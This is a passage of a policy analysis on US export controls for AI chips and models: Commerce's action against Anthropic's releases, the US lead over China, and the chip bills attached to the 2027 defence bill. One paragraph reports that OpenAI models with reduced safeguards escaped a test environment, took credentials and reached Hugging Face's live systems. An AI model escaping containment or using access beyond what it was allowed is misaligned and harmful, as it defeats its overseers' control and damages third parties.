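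Under the letter, Anthropic could still keep its chips, start new training runs and give its American employees unlimited access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Its foreign employees lost access for two weeks, which must have slowed some of its research. But Anthropic launched another model, Claude Sonnet 5, on the day the controls ended (Baran 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

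Internal use can also be dangerous. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, whose safeguards it had reduced for a test, had escaped from what it believed was an isolated test environment. The models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that officials focus too much on the terms of public release and too little on how companies contain their models. A licence to serve foreign customers would not have prevented this accident, which happened in a test that involved no customers.

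The letter does seem to have changed how other companies think about releases. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that on 26 June, the day of the partial reprieve, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners. OpenAI said the government had requested this and called it a short-term step. It had received no public order, but it had just seen what happened to a competitor that refused. In July, Kessler was asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate with a voluntary scheme. He said that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread.

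This threat is strongest against companies that depend on foreign customers or staff, which currently includes all the leading American developers. It is weaker against a developer that keeps its best model for its own use. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, observes that policymakers are moving from controlling things, such as weights and chips, towards controlling who may use a capability and for what. Export law lets them do that at the border, but not inside a company.

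In its June statement, Anthropic said that officials should be able to block unsafe releases under a statutory process that is fair, clear and based on technical facts. It complained that Commerce had followed no such process.

### Caution or a race?

Chip controls might also influence American developers indirectly, by slowing their Chinese competitors. Supporters hope that a longer lead will give American companies time to be careful. A company that is nine months ahead can spend a month on extra tests and still be first.

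By Raschka's measure, the best Chinese open-weight model was about 95 days behind the best public American models in July 2026. The 18-day suspension of Fable 5 equaled about a fifth of that lead, and the 30 days of government access envisaged in Trump's June order would equal almost a third. If export controls extended the lead to nine months, 30 days would be a ninth of it.

An American developer's closest competitors are other American developers. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5, customers could switch to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Export controls cannot widen the gap between these two companies, which are both in California. Woodward and Rogoyski also describe strong commercial pressure to keep releasing models. The developers are heavily in debt from training them, and a Google memo leaked in 2023 warned that no developer had a lasting technical advantage. A company under that pressure may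 well use a longer lead over China to earn more money instead of testing for longer.

Stan reports that in October Michael questioned companies that ask the government to stop them from doing something dangerous so that rivals do not get there first. Michael seemed to find the request suspicious, but it makes sense if each company would slow down only when the others had to as well. Export controls could help by holding back foreign developers while American ones waited, but they cannot make the American companies wait.

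The opposing argument is that the controls make the race worse. They signal to Chinese leaders that the United States regards AI as a contest it must win, which gives China reason to spend more and American companies an excuse to resist safety rules. They also leave more of the world's best chips for American developers to train on, which would speed up those developers as well as widen their lead over China. A developer that has fallen behind may be tempted to skip tests to catch up, so a longer American lead could make Chinese models less safe even if it made American ones safer.

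The evidence does not settle the dispute. Anthropic at first gave an earlier version of Mythos only to a few partners because of its hacking abilities. This fits the hope that a company with a lead will sometimes use it to be cautious, although Anthropic's own policies may have influenced the decision more than the state of Chinese AI did. On the other side, Biden's reporting duty ended in 2025 while the chip controls on China stayed in place. The controls were meant to protect America's lead, but the government did not use that lead as an opportunity to supervise training at home. The new limits on renting chips abroad may offer a better test. If they widen the gap with China after February 2027, researchers can check whether American developers spend longer testing their models before release.

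## What has Congress done about the controls?

By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a law on AI chip exports to China, though its leaders had agreed to put three bills on the subject into the annual defence bill. Two earlier bills had each passed one chamber. None of the five would limit what an American company may train in the United States.

| Bill | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
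|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Make chipmakers serve American buyers before exporting to China | In the Senate's defence bill of October 2025, then dropped |
| Remote Access Security Act | Let BIS control the use of chips over a network | Passed the House in January 2026, not enacted |
| Chip Security Act | Require checks on where exported chips are | Leaders agreed to add it to the 2027 defence bill |
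| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and let Congress review other licences | Same |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment, or restrict it for them | Same |

### American buyers first

The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to offer their chips to American companies before exporting them to China and other "countries of concern". The Senate included the act in the defence bill it passed in October 2025. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia lobbied against the act with White House support. Negotiators from the two chambers left it out of the final text.

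President Trump signed that defence bill on 18 December 2025. The House had passed it by 312 votes to 112 and the Senate by 77 to 20 (Holland & Knight, 2025). Both margins exceed the two thirds needed to override a veto. The White House got its way in the negotiations over the text, before it would have needed to win a vote.

Four weeks later, BIS put a weaker version of the GAIN AI Act's requirement into its H200 rule, which makes exporters certify that sales to China will not delay American orders. BIS can remove that condition at any time, which it could not have done if the act had become law.

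### Remote access

The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to the activities that ECRA lets Commerce control, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. BIS could then require a licence for remote access even if no goods had moved and their end use had not changed.

The bill would matter most for data centres in the United States, which BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access does not cover. BIS could require a licence to rent chips in those data centres to a Chinese developer. The bill might also cover foreign customers who use an American AI model over the internet, depending on how courts read "access". Coverage of those customers was the weakest point in Commerce's letter to Anthropic.

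### Where are the chips?

The Chip Security Act deals with smuggling. The Senate version, from Arkansas Republican Tom Cotton, would require advanced chips to have a way of tracking their location, and exporters would have to notify the government if someone diverted or tampered with the chips, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Faisal describes a looser version in December, under which Commerce could require either location tracking or inventory monitoring.

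One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies to a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets an answer within 2 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 400 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 200 kilometres. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least:

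2 × 2,600 ÷ 200 = 26 milliseconds

A smuggler can delay the chip's reply but not speed it up, so fooling the test would require extracting the chip's secret key and answering from a computer near the server. This is why the duty to report tampering matters.

BIS had only 12 export control officers abroad in mid-2025, so automatic location checks could cover far more chips than inspectors can. But the checks would not identify who was using a chip. A Chinese developer renting servers in Malaysia through a shell company would pass, because the chips would be where the seller had said they were.

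### A ban on Blackwell

The AI Overwatch Act, sponsored in the Senate by Indiana Republican Jim Banks, goes furthest in limiting the President's choices. According to Faisal's summary, it would bar Nvidia and its competitors from selling Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The bill also covers Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centres and would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.

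The ban would change little at first, since BIS already presumes it will deny export licenses for Blackwell chips. But it would stop the President from reversing that policy, as he did for the H200.

If Trump signed the ban in December 2026, the minimum period would end in June 2028. At the pace that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, a doubling every 1.43 years, the best chips in June 2028 would be faster than those of late 2026 by a factor of about:

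2^(1.5 ÷ 1.43) ≈ 2.1

A B200 has about 2.3 times the computing power of an H200. By the time the ban could lapse, Blackwell chips would trail the newest chips by a similar margin or more. A future President could then make the same case for selling them that Trump made for selling the H200.

The 30-day review gives Congress limited power to block a licence. Since a 1983 Supreme Court decision, Congress has been able to overturn an executive decision only by passing a measure that the President can veto, so it would normally need two thirds of both chambers to stop a licence that the White House wanted. Congress already reviews large arms sales in this way, and in 2019 Trump vetoed several of its attempts to block them.

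The review would at least tell members of Congress about a sale before the chips shipped. Without it, they would depend on disclosures such as Brian Mast's release of the licence figures in November 2026, which came about six months after the period the figures covered.

### The machines that make the chips

The MATCH Act concerns chipmaking equipment. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, introduced it in the Senate with Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, and two others. According to Roll Call, the bill would first require the Commerce and State departments to work with allies on controls that keep equipment from chipmakers in adversarial countries. If an ally did not adopt them, the United States would apply its own licence requirements to that ally's companies.

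Allies would have 150 days to align their controls. The companies with the most at stake are the Dutch firm ASML and the Japanese firm Tokyo Electron. ASML still sells China older deep ultraviolet lithography machines, the kind SMIC uses to print Huawei's AI chips. It expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its revenue in 2026.

An earlier draft would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China. Negotiators changed the ban to a requirement for American permission, which gives BIS back a good deal of discretion over how often to grant it.

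### How the bills reached the defence bill

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) sets military policy and authorises defence spending. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so members often attach measures that might never get a vote of their own. A President can block one of these measures only by vetoing the whole bill. Trump vetoed the bill for 2021, for reasons unrelated to chip controls, and Congress overrode him.

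The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved all three chip bills in early 2026, including its version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March. On 15 July, WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported that Senator Banks had got his bill into the Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027. By then senators were moving to include all three, and Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

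The defence bill was in trouble for reasons unrelated to chips. Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version in mid-July to protest against the war in Iran. The House passed its version on 22 July by only 216 votes to 212. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, adds that House Republicans arranged to attach a voter identification bill to it, and that Trump had said he would sign no other legislation until he received the voter identification bill.

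By September, Republicans had agreed to put the chip bills in the manager's amendment, a package of changes that the leaders of the Armed Services Committee negotiate in advance. Congress then put off the larger bill until after the November elections.

A scandal broke in the same month over Jensen Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence suspects of being a Chinese agent. On 9 November, Banks and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, said the scandal made the bills more urgent, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026).

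The last approval needed was from Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Banking Committee, which oversees export controls in the Senate. He gave it on 3 December, shortly before he opened a hearing where Huang testified. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico as saying that Scott had never before signalled support for the bills. At the hearing, he said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

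The agreement does not make the bills law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a draft of the defence bill dated 8 December, had not yet been introduced. The chip measures will take effect only if both chambers pass a version that includes them and the President signs it or Congress overrides his veto. The GAIN AI Act was dropped from the defence bill at this stage a year earlier. Any bill not enacted by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, will have to start again.

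The White House opposed the GAIN AI Act in 2025 but did not comment on the three new bills when Reuters asked in November 2026. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports the bills, called White House agreement "the hurdle" but thought siding with Nvidia would now hurt the administration.

### Should the President be free to bargain?

Supporters of the bills think the executive has shown it cannot be trusted with the choice. In September, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, Schumer called Trump "the very first president who has negotiated away our export controls". Warren said Congress should set the policy by legislation instead of leaving it to talks with China in which technology executives have a say. Scissors and Wong (2026), of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research institute, make a similar complaint in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an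 Opportunity for Congress*. They write that Washington cannot claim to want to win the AI race while "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes".

The White House replied to Schumer that the Biden administration had let critical technology flow abroad, and that Trump had built "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history". The first claim is partly fair, since Biden's BIS did not control the H800 until late 2023. The second is hard to reconcile with the H200 licences.

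The case for leaving the President free to change the controls is that he can trade them for concessions. When BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule, China paused some of its restrictions on rare earths, and a President bound by statute could not have offered that suspension. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also worries about retaliation. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) cites unnamed officials who recall him warning Trump on 5 November that restrictions on companies suspected of diverting chips "will start a trade war with China". His colleagues answered that China was already doing what he feared.

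That account also weakens the case for discretion, because it suggests that the President did not always exercise it himself. Caputo and Curi report that Trump approved action against suspected diversion in May, August and November 2026, and that Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, delayed it. Commerce denied part of the story. BIS did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until 23 November, about six months after the first reported approval. A statutory deadline would have applied to Lutnick even if he disagreed with the policy.

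Limits set by Congress can also help a president negotiate. If Congress has banned Blackwell sales until mid-2028, Xi gains nothing by asking Trump for them, and Trump can offer other things. The ban becomes a disadvantage if the United States badly needs something from China and China will accept only those chips in return.

The chip industry's objections are mainly commercial. On 3 September the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, led a letter asking congressional leaders to keep the Chip Security Act out of the defence bill. It argued that even the impression of more government control over American technology would make foreign customers distrust it. Roll Call, citing Axios, reported that Anthropic did not join the lobbying. In a column, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, former Republican congressman Tiahrt (2026) urged Congress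 to leave such measures out to avoid harming the AI chip industry.

Nvidia has weakened the objection to tracking. On 30 November it announced that foreign cloud companies specialising in AI chips would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. Nvidia's scheme may alarm customers less than a federal mandate, but under either one an American organisation would know where the chips are.

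Nvidia had also argued that nobody was smuggling its chips, until the Justice Department brought indictments in 2025. At the December hearing, Huang accepted that computers containing the chips do reach China, though CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal* reports that he had "great confidence" that Nvidia's customers were not sending them. He also seems to have softened on legislation. Banks said Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his bill and asked why Huang now supported it.

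Congress can pressure the executive without passing legislation. The Banking Committee voted on 3 December to subpoena Lutnick if he failed to appear at a hearing on 17 December. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, said that Lutnick's earlier reluctance had led to "two more holds" on nominees for Commerce posts. Such pressure can delay appointments and extract documents, but it does not stop BIS from issuing a licence.

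### What would a statute change?

The Overwatch Act's clearest effect would be to set minimum controls that the administration could not loosen. In 2025 the administration stopped H20 sales and allowed them again within about three months, and nothing in ECRA prevented this. If the Overwatch Act were in force, the administration could not lawfully license a Blackwell chip for China during the ban.

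The administration could still decline to enforce the ban, as it did with the AI Diffusion Rule, but that would protect Nvidia less. A company that relied on Commerce's word in 2025 was trusting the agency that had written the rule and could repeal it. Commerce cannot repeal an act of Congress, and a later administration could prosecute sales that broke it. Nvidia's lawyers would probably not let the company take that risk for one product.

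A statute would also be slower to correct. BIS replaced its first chip thresholds after 375 days, by which time Nvidia had designed the A800 and H800 around them. If Congress had written the link-speed test into law, only Congress could have removed it, and the defence bill gives members just one dependable opportunity a year to make such changes. The House first passed a remote access bill in 2024. More than two years later, neither that bill nor its successor had become law, but BIS had issued a rule on the same problem.

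Congress can avoid much of this problem by setting only minimum restrictions. Suppose a law bans sales of chips above a certain computing power and lets BIS impose stricter limits. If Nvidia designs a chip just below the line, BIS can restrict it without waiting for Congress. Congress would have to step in only if the law was too strict, for example if its definition accidentally covered ordinary gaming cards. It could let Commerce grant narrow waivers for such cases, but a President could use a loosely worded waiver power to bargain away the minimum restrictions.

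The effect on lawsuits is harder to predict. Under *Changji*, the Entity List case, a challenger must show that the agency broke a "clear and mandatory" prohibition, and ECRA contains very few. An 18-month ban would be one, but the challenger would still need to show that the licence had harmed it. Nvidia would not sue over a licence it had asked for, and individual members of Congress usually lack standing. The GAIN AI Act would have created plaintiffs better able to show harm, such as an American start-up that could not get chips while Nvidia shipped them to Shanghai.

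New statutes would mostly make it harder for companies to challenge a control. A data centre in Malaysia can currently argue that ECRA never covered rented computing power, but the Remote Access Security Act would end that argument. The MATCH Act would give BIS express authority over foreign equipment makers, which might otherwise question how far American jurisdiction reaches.

Where Congress places the new text could affect how far courts can review BIS's decisions under it. ECRA exempts "functions exercised under this subchapter" from ordinary judicial review. If Congress inserts the chip provisions into that subchapter, the exemption will cover them too, unless Congress provides otherwise. If it enacts them as separate sections of the defence bill, a challenger might be able to attack BIS's evidence and reasoning, as DJI did with the Pentagon's blacklist.
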